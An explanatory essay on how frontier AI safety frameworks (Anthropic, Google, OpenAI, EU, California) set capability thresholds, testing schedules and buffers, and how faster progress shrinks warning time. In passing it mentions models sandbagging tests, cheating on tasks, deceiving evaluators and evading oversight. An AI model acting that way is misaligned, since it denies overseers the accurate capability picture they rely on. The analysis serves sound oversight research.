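# How frontier safety frameworks lose warning time when capability trends bend

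## Safety frameworks, capability measures and warning time

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities that would make its models seriously dangerous and commits to stronger safeguards once a model comes near them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

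Most frameworks rely on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take some other action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the possible triggers. Capability thresholds are a compromise between limits on training computation and limits on risk itself. Training computation is easy to measure, but better algorithms keep lowering the amount a dangerous model needs. A limit on risk, stated as a probability and a number of deaths, would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably for AI.

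One threshold in Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes one possible test, in which novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much access raises their success rate. If the increase is large, the developer applies safeguards. Anthropic's include filters that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. They also include security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights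 can run the model without the filters.

### Why tests come in rounds and safeguards take months

Even a largely automated evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first learn how the new model behaves and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check by hand whether the model cheated.

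Tests for dangerous capabilities add to this, because testers must find out what a determined attacker could get from the model with its safety training removed and good prompts and tools added. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, the company aimed to complete a full round of tests and the resulting decision within about a month. Developers therefore run full rounds at intervals, under rules that vary by company, and rely on the last result in between.

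Safeguards take even longer to prepare. Some are software, but security against theft involves the whole company. For its stronger security standard in 2025, Anthropic listed physical security, encryption, an inventory of the software used in development, controls on hardware purchases, traps for intruders and independent testing by expert attackers. It expected the standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. No company can hire those people and rebuild those systems in the week after a bad test result, so months is a reasonable working assumption. A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can block whole topics, fall back on a weaker model or move the weights to an isolated network as a stopgap. These measures make the model less useful or slow research, and they also have to be prepared in advance.

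### The timeline

Developers therefore need warning before a model reaches the threshold. They usually set an alarm level, a test result below the threshold that they expect to see while there is still time to prepare. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set a "checkpoint" well short of its thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The checkpoint was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

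The buffer is the distance between the alarm level and the threshold. A developer can state it in terms of capability, effective compute (explained below) or time. The timeline uses invented months to show how a buffer gives a developer notice.

```
0      1      2      3      4      5      6      7      8  month
|------|------|------|------|------|------|------|------|
A             B             C      D                    E

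|<- testing interval (4) -->|
                            |<---->| reporting delay (1)
                                   |<-warning time (3)->|
              |<------- buffer, as time (6) ----------->|

A  first round of tests: model below the alarm level
B  model reaches the alarm level; nobody knows yet
C  second round of tests
D  decision-makers have a result they can act on
E  model crosses the threshold
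```

The testing interval runs from one full round of tests to the next. Developers can also define it as an amount of growth in effective compute, but its length in months then depends on how fast they train. The reporting delay runs from the test to a result that decision-makers can act on. Warning time is the time from that result to the crossing of the threshold, and it is negative if the crossing comes first.

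In this example, three of the six months of buffer remain after two months of waiting for the next round and one month of reporting. The warning time depends partly on when the model happens to reach the alarm level. It would have been one month if the model had reached that level the day after the first round, and five months if it had done so the day before the second. None of these is enough if the safeguards take six months to build. The drawing also shows an exact date for crossing the threshold, which nobody can observe in practice because a threshold such as "significant help" to a novice is a matter of judgement.

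Reporting delay is easy to overlook because it seems like an administrative detail. Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports that describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Its August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". The delay affects outside readers more than Anthropic's executives, but those readers include anyone who might want to check the executives' judgement.

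A buffer is usually defined as a gap in capability, but the people building safeguards need to know how much time they have. Converting the gap into time requires knowing how fast capability is increasing, which requires a scale to measure it on.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute has grown by a factor of K when performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have from training the earlier model with K times the computation. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, using three times the computation with algorithms that are three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

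The computation is a matter of record inside the company. The efficiency has to be estimated, and the estimates are loose. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote a model's capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is the return on extra computation and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They took k from three families of LLaMA models, because within a family the training recipe stays the same while F varies, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Depending on the family, the factor could be anything from 1 to 50.

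A second weakness, more serious for warning time, is that measures taken during pretraining miss gains from later training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Effective compute measured during pretraining also misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic knew in 2025 that it had no good measure of improvements made after pretraining, so it used elapsed time instead, treating six months' worth of them as grounds for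 a new round of tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses test results instead. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. Individual benchmarks soon stop being useful because models score near 100 per cent, and models tested on different benchmarks are hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

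The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues give the formula as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent.

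An example with two imaginary models shows how this links separate tests. Let α be 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one, so the hard one is two units more difficult. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 27 per cent. The step from 12 to 27 per cent is one unit on the logistic curve, so B is one unit above A and should score about 73 per cent on the easy benchmark. Real scores can be compared in a similar way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 8 per cent on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 19 per cent, which ranks GPT-5 mini as the more capable model. GPT-5 mini also scored 78 per cent on a mock version of a school mathematics competition, which ranks that test as easier than FrontierMath.

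Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no dates or training computation, so a bend in the resulting scores cannot come from an assumption about the trend. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. To help readers interpret a value, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into the expected score on each benchmark.

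Textbook item response theory uses results for single questions, but these are often unavailable, so the method uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead. As a result, splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight. A single number also can't show specialisation. Several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A threshold for biological weapons concerns one skill, and a general index is only a proxy for it.

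Individual scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, with many internal benchmarks. The summary page *Epoch AI* explains that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

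### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest included picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Among the longest was speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, an eight-hour job. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, 2,529 hours of work in all, and for most tasks the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a success curve:

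P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the success curve passes through 50 per cent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the task length at 80 per cent success was only 15 minutes. The success curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so these figures imply roughly a 20 per cent success rate on tasks of nearly four hours.

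The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The success rate falls with task length as if the risk of failure built up during a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions that data from many different tasks cannot separate such a risk from differences between the tasks.

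If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model looks better than it should, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend, which measures the speed of progress, more than any single horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and got somewhat different horizons, mostly within the earlier margins of error.

The larger problem is that the scale is weakest at the top, where the newest models fall, and those are the models a safety framework most needs to place. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, as foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

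### The question

Developers choose their alarm levels, buffers and testing intervals in advance, based almost entirely on the past pace of progress. If progress speeds up between two tests, they get less warning than they planned for. Anthropic, for example, was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a Scripps News story based on METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

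Recessions are a useful comparison because they are also changes of trend that people must recognise from late and noisy data. Economists have tried to do this for decades, and their successes and failures are on record.

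## What testing schedules assume about progress between tests

In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers put numbers on how far a model could advance before they tested it again. They have since dropped most of those numbers. Their schedules still assume a rate of progress, but that assumption is now harder to find in the frameworks.

### Anthropic's schedules

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute rose fourfold, including during a training run, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on narrower material). Anthropic aimed to leave a sixfold gap in effective compute between its alarm level and the threshold.

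If a test finds a model just short of the alarm level, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the threshold. Anthropic wanted that remainder so it could keep training while staff ran the tests. If a model reached the alarm level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model turned out to have already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

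A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) relaxed the schedule. It kept the fourfold trigger but let six months of improvements made after pretraining build up before a new round of tests. Anthropic says in a changelog that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. The revision also dropped the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Staff would instead estimate informally how further training and research would change the results.

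A careful test twice a year may well catch more than a hurried one every quarter. The old three-month rule was also awkward to follow, because it implied that staff had to finish each round within three months of the last without knowing how long the round would take. Anthropic once overran by three days. But critics objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and had set no date for the check. They could accept a six-month interval while models were far from dangerous. Once models were closer to a threshold and progress was faster, they wanted Anthropic to test each final model before release, though they admitted that this would delay releases and tempt the company to rush the tests.

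Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, drops both triggers. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it decides when to run the tests behind each report.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks than earlier models, either from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or from automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish, but the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. In February the rule for internal models covered every threshold in the policy, including the ones for chemical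 and biological weapons, but version 3.4 removed weapons from that rule.

### Google and OpenAI

In its May 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned to design early warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold rise in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level".

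The interval and the buffer were therefore about the same size. A model just short of the alarm level at one test could use up nearly the whole buffer before the next, so Google could count on finding out before the model reached the dangerous capability level, but not on having time to build safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development or deployment. Google also set separate limits for compute and fine-tuning progress. A model with five times the effective compute and ten weeks of fine-tuning progress would exceed neither limit, yet its combined gains could be larger than either limit allowed for.

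Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains no such figures. Google makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After later rounds of training, it runs a lighter check to see whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer has become too small.

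Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which lie below the critical levels and mark capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on that smaller scale. Another covers models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Tracked levels require safeguards in proportion to the harm a model could already do, while alert thresholds, which are easy to confuse with them, require a plan for what the model's successors may do.

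OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) stated the purpose of forecasting most plainly. The company planned to forecast risks so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. It also chose the shortest testing interval of the three companies, with new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployment instead. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal-only AI agents that substantially extend what the company's systems can do. By then, OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning brought new capabilities with less training. It therefore wanted quick tests that could keep up with its releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that the quick ones were still accurate.

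### The European and Californian rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it run light tests during development at trigger points they choose, which they can define by time or training computation, for example. They make a full assessment before release and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, includes a section for these estimates.

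California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the Californian and European rules require. Neither the Californian nor the European rules specify how large a buffer must be.

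| Framework or law | Growth in effective compute before a new test | Time or event that calls for a test or report | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 6× |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 6 months of later improvements | No fixed size |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None | Report every 3–6 months, plus analyses of much stronger models | No fixed size |
| Google, 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6× or 3 months |
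| Google, 2026 | None | First external release | No fixed size |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | Major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed size |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | Release, or major internal use | No fixed size |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's choice | Release, then updates every 6 months | No fixed size |
| Senate Bill 53 | None | Release, plus summaries on internal use, normally every 3 months | None |

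### The argument that these schedules give enough notice

None of the companies sets out in full why its schedule should give enough notice. The argument needs five premises:

1. The yardstick that prompts a new round of tests rises when the dangerous capability rises.
2. Until the next round, progress stays near its past pace.
3. The developer knows roughly where the threshold lies.
4. The developer tests its strongest model, including any it uses only internally.
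5. The developer can have safeguards ready in the time the buffer allows.

If all five assumptions hold, the alarm comes before a model crosses the threshold and leaves time to act. They needn't hold exactly, because a generous buffer absorbs small errors. But there are serious objections to each.

Between full rounds of testing, developers watch a cheaper measure and start a new round when it has moved far enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), they choose screening benchmarks partly because general skills such as mathematical reasoning correlate with performance in specialised fields. A general measure can miss progress in a narrow area that matters for weapons. A model can also gain a capability without any change to its weights when somebody releases a better tool for it to use. A larger example is the reasoning advances that OpenAI described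 in 2025, which a measure based on the amount of training would have understated. An error in the measure is worse than an error in a single test, because the developer may not start the test at all.

Developers have some control over the pace of progress because they know their own training plans. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies that raise capability in small, planned steps usually have fewer surprises. Yet Anthropic's 2025 standard made an exception for surprises, which would include a bend in the trend. Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

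The developers also expect the pace to change. One danger OpenAI lists is AI that speeds up AI research so much that new risks emerge faster than the company's current oversight can identify them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for adding a threshold for AI research in 2024. By their reasoning, past pace is a fair guide to future pace only until models contribute a lot to research. Models that do are also the most likely to be near other thresholds.

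A developer that doesn't know exactly where a threshold lies can set its alarm low. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and its alarm for autonomous capabilities was a pass on half the tasks. It said this low bar was how it created the buffer. But the policy gives no evidence that a model passing half the tasks is a factor of six away from the threshold, rather than a factor of two or twenty. The threshold also changed in 2024, when Anthropic decided that the autonomous capabilities it had first worried about did not call for stronger safeguards and made that threshold a checkpoint for further testing.

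Anthropic's 2025 policy handled some of this uncertainty well. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. That protects against a misplaced threshold as long as the safeguards are ready, though it may mean applying them long before they are necessary. Google's policy, by contrast, allows the company to raise an alert threshold if a model sets off the alert but Google judges it still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original alert was too cautious, but if Google's judgement is wrong, it loses some of its warning time.

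Developers have good reason to find out what their strongest internal model can do, but many of the rules apply only when a model is about to be released. Waiting until then is defensible for misuse by people with few resources, because they need access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that other capabilities are dangerous earlier. An autonomous model could take unexpected actions inside the company, a deceptive one could undermine the tests, and a well-equipped attacker could steal the weights during training. A model might also do research inside a company for months before its release prompts a full assessment. Anthropic's rule for internal models and the regular summaries California requires narrow this gap.

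Even when a developer tests the right model, the result may be wrong. A model in the middle of training hasn't had all its fine-tuning, so a test may understate what the finished model will do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to develop a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

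Months of notice were a reasonable target for the security standard that Anthropic prepared in 2025. The safeguards for more dangerous models may not exist yet. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that protecting such models from theft by states would need new security research and several years of planning. A sixfold buffer lasts less than ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, the pace in an example from Anthropic's current policy. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, has since written that the highest level on the research organisation RAND's security scale isn't currently possible. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for its most dangerous category of capability, and promised to halt development until it had. Google may decide on the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level that requires them.

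The original answer to this objection was that a developer that ran out of notice would pause until its safeguards were finished, so a short warning would delay development without making it less safe. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that pausing would put it behind less careful competitors. It kept narrower promises to delay, for example if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice. Warning time now matters more than it did in 2023, because a developer that gets too little and doesn't pause will for a while have a dangerous model without the safeguards it had planned.

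These failures are also likely to occur together. A new training method that works unusually well could raise capability faster than before, produce gains that a measure based on pretraining would not capture, and leave less time for safeguards. A buffer large enough for any one of these problems may be too small for all three.

### Does direct testing remove the need for a forecast?

A defender of the frameworks could reply that this criticism misreads them. Developers test the model itself, so the trend is irrelevant to the result. If the model can't help a novice make a weapon, it doesn't need the safeguards for models that can.

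A sound test of a finished model requires no forecast, because its result is the same whether progress has been fast or slow. Waiting six months to test again does require one. The developer goes on training and adding tools during those months, and it assumes that nothing it builds is likely to cross the threshold unnoticed.

Developers' own documents and the European Code suggest that testing schedules rely on forecasts of progress between tests. Google designed its 2024 tests to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the tests ran again. Anthropic required testers to forecast how a model would do on the same tasks at the start of the next round. It called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them until they could support judgements about risk. The European Code explicitly requires forecasts, in the form of estimated dates for reaching higher tiers of risk.

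A developer could test every model before anyone uses it. This would almost eliminate the interval between tests and the need to predict progress during it. OpenAI and Google have moved in this direction by tying tests to releases. One obstacle is that simulated attacks, the most realistic tests, take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

Even with unlimited testing, a developer would still need a forecast to set the buffer, unless it was willing to delay using its models. A test just before use can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but the security work that should already be done by then takes months. If the developer didn't start that work earlier, based on a forecast, it must hold the model back until the work is finished.

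### Calendar triggers and compute triggers

The assumption about progress is clearest in a calendar rule. A rule that requires testing every six months allows for a certain amount of progress between tests, and if progress speeds up, more of it happens before the next test. A rule that requires a test after each fourfold rise in effective compute adjusts automatically when compute grows faster, because the rise takes less time and the next test comes sooner.

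That advantage depends on what the yardstick measures. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, and then progress doubles in pace, so that each year brings two of the old years' progress, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A yardstick based on pretraining shows the extra progress if it comes from larger training runs and more efficient pretraining, but still shows ninefold growth if it comes from reinforcement learning.

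| | Original pace | Doubled pace, all recorded | Doubled pace, half recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True growth in a year | 9× | 81× | 81× |
| Months until a 4× trigger | 7.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| True growth by then | 4× | 4× | 16× |
| True growth in 3 months | 1.7× | 3× | 3× |
| True growth in 6 months | 3× | 9× | 9× |

With a sixfold buffer, a model just short of the alarm level crosses the threshold if it grows more than sixfold before the next test. The compute trigger prompts a test in time if it records the whole acceleration. If it records only half, the model has grown sixteenfold and is well past the threshold by the time the trigger calls for a test. When the pace doubles, whatever the cause, testing every six months is too slow to catch the model before it crosses, but testing every three months is still enough.

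Anthropic's original fourfold trigger and three-month limit would therefore have led to a test before the crossing in every column. The 2024 version would not have done so in the last column, even if Anthropic had kept its sixfold buffer. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show what Anthropic gave up for more thorough tests. The calendar limit protected against progress that the yardstick couldn't record, and Anthropic doubled it to six months at about the time such progress was becoming important.

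A measure based on benchmark results, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would reflect most causes of faster progress, including reinforcement learning. But it can't trigger a test as early as a measure of training compute can, because someone has to run the benchmarks first.

Even if a compute trigger captures all progress, it only fixes how much further progress is needed to reach the threshold, not how long that will take. In Anthropic's 2023 design, a 1.5-fold increase in compute could remain when the tests began. If progress were twice as fast, developers would cover that distance in half the time, but safeguards would take just as long to build.

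## How much notice is lost when progress speeds up or jumps

Faster progress shortens the buffer but not the testing interval or the reporting delay. Because the interval and the delay both use up part of the buffer, the remaining warning time shrinks by a larger proportion than the buffer does. A bend is any lasting departure of capability from its earlier trend, and the loss of warning time depends on the bend's size and kind.

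### Three kinds of bend

Suppose capability has been rising by one point a month, and something changes after month 2. These figures are invented.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| One-off jump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Change of slope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| Change of regime | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 5 | 7.25 | 10 | 37 |

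In a one-off jump, capability gains several months of progress at once and then rises at the old pace. In this example, it gains four extra points in month 3 and stays four points above the old trend. An unusually large training run could cause such a jump if the developer didn't follow it with even larger ones.

After a change of slope, capability rises steadily at a different rate (two points a month in the table). Forecasts based on the old rate get worse every month, but once forecasters know the new rate, they can extrapolate as before.

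A change of regime is a change in what drives progress, after which forecasters can no longer rely on the old trend. In the last row, AI models have begun to do some of the research, and each month's gain is half a point larger than the one before. Even a forecaster who fits a straight line to only the last few months will underestimate future progress. Other changes of regime could slow progress, or make no visible difference at first.

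All three rows reach 10 in month 6, so a developer who tested only in that month couldn't tell them apart. By month 12 they reach 16, 22 and 37.

A real trend can bend in more than one way at once. Epoch AI fits one line to the leading models that came before reasoning models, and another to the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The slope rises from 6 points a year to 14. The trend also jumps, since on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the new line is at 137.3 and the old one at about 132.6. The gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the old pace, but its size is doubtful because the uncertainty ranges around the two lines overlap. The shift was arguably a change of regime too, because it came from a new way of training, even though progress has since followed a fairly straight line.

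A measurement artefact is a change in scores without a matching change in capability. Suppose a model's score goes from 6 to 10 after testers repair some broken tasks. If they run an older model on the repaired test and it also gains four points, the increase came from the repairs.

In 2026, OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It was still well ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the advance was real, but the first score exaggerated it.

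Artefacts can also hide a bend. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Some people argued that it was no better at cyber tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show.

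### The worst case

Warning time is shortest when a model reaches the alarm level just after a round of tests, since the whole testing interval and the reporting delay then come out of the buffer. Let b be the buffer in months at the old pace, k the speed-up, d the testing interval and r the reporting delay, both in months. At k times the old pace, the model crosses the buffer in b/k months, so

worst-case warning time = b/k − d − r

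With a six-month buffer, a three-month testing interval and a one-month reporting delay, a developer gets two months' notice at the old pace (6 − 3 − 1). If progress is one and a half times as fast (k = 1.5), the buffer lasts four months and the developer gets no notice. At k = 1.9, close to the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the buffer lasts 3.2 months, and the model crosses the threshold about 0.8 months before the alarm.

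The wait for the next round is usually shorter than the full interval d. If the model is equally likely to reach the alarm level at any point between two rounds, the average wait is half the interval, so d/2 replaces d in the formula.

| Speed-up (k) | Buffer lasts | Worst-case warning time | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old pace) | 6.0 months | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.5 | 4.0 months | 0 | 1.5 months |
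| 1.9 | 3.2 months | −0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 3 | 2.0 months | −2.0 months | −0.5 months |

Individual cases vary widely around the average of 0.7 months at k = 1.9. In about 28 per cent of them, the model would cross the threshold before the alarm. If the safeguards take two months to finish, the developer would always have enough time at the old pace, but in only about 5 per cent of cases at k = 1.9.

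A modest speed-up can remove all of the warning time. At k = 1.5 the buffer shrinks by a third, from six months to four, but the testing interval and reporting delay still take up four months, so the worst-case notice falls from two months to zero. In general, the proportion of notice lost is b/(b − d − r) times the proportion of the buffer lost. That ratio is 3 in this example. With a twelve-month buffer and the same testing schedule it would be 1.5, so at k = 1.5 the developer would keep four of its original eight months of notice. Schedules that start with the least notice are therefore the most sensitive to a change of pace.

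Under Google's 2024 rule, the interval and buffer are equal, so the worst-case warning time is −r, where r is the reporting delay, even if progress doesn't speed up. With a one-month reporting delay, the result would have arrived a month after the crossing in the worst case.

The formula assumes that progress has already sped up when the model reaches the alarm level. If progress instead sped up to 1.9 times the old pace two months later, the worst case would be about 0.1 months of notice rather than −0.8. The formula also assumes that the developer keeps to its old schedule, as it would until it noticed the speed-up. The value of k must reflect the speed-up in the dangerous capability, which may be quite different from the speed-up in general ability.

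### Jumps and changes of regime

A jump worth j months of progress at the old pace immediately cuts the buffer before the crossing from b months to b − j. A four-month jump therefore gives a worst-case warning time of 6 − 4 − 3 − 1, or −2 months, and an average of −0.5 months. For this buffer, a four-month jump reduces warning time as much as a tripling of the pace.

A one-off jump and a steeper trend have similar effects only up to the first threshold. After a jump, progress returns to its old pace, so the next threshold has its full buffer again unless the jump has already carried the model into it. A steeper trend shortens all later buffers until the developer enlarges them.

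The timing of a jump matters as much as its size. A model that jumps from ten months below the alarm level to six months below it uses none of the buffer. If a jump is larger than the buffer, the model can go from below the alarm level to above the threshold in one step. The formula for jumps then doesn't apply, because the crossing can't happen before the jump. In the worst case, the jump comes right after a round of tests, and the developer learns of it four months later, whatever its size.

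In a change of regime, there may be no single value of k to put into the formula. In the last row of the first table, for example, if the model is at the alarm level when progress begins to accelerate, the first six points take about 3.3 months and the next six only 1.9. The developer would be 0.7 months late for the first threshold. It might then calculate that progress had been 1.8 times the old pace and enlarge the second buffer from six points to eleven, which would last six months at that pace. But progress would be faster still by then, so the eleven points would last only 3.2 months and the developer would be late again, by about 0.8 months.

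### What a compute trigger changes

Under a compute trigger, d is no longer fixed. If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, a fourfold rise takes

12 × log 4 / log G months

which is 7.2 months for tenfold annual growth. At twice that pace, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year (10 × 10), and the same rise takes 3.6 months. Since the interval now shrinks along with the buffer, the worst-case warning time is (b − d)/k − r.

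Anthropic's original design could leave a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. At tenfold growth a year, covering that distance takes 2.1 months, so a one-month reporting delay leaves 1.1 months of notice. At hundredfold growth a year, it takes just over one month, and the same delay leaves less than two days.

Even a compute trigger that records all of the speed-up loses nearly all its notice when the pace doubles, because people still need a month to run and interpret the tests.

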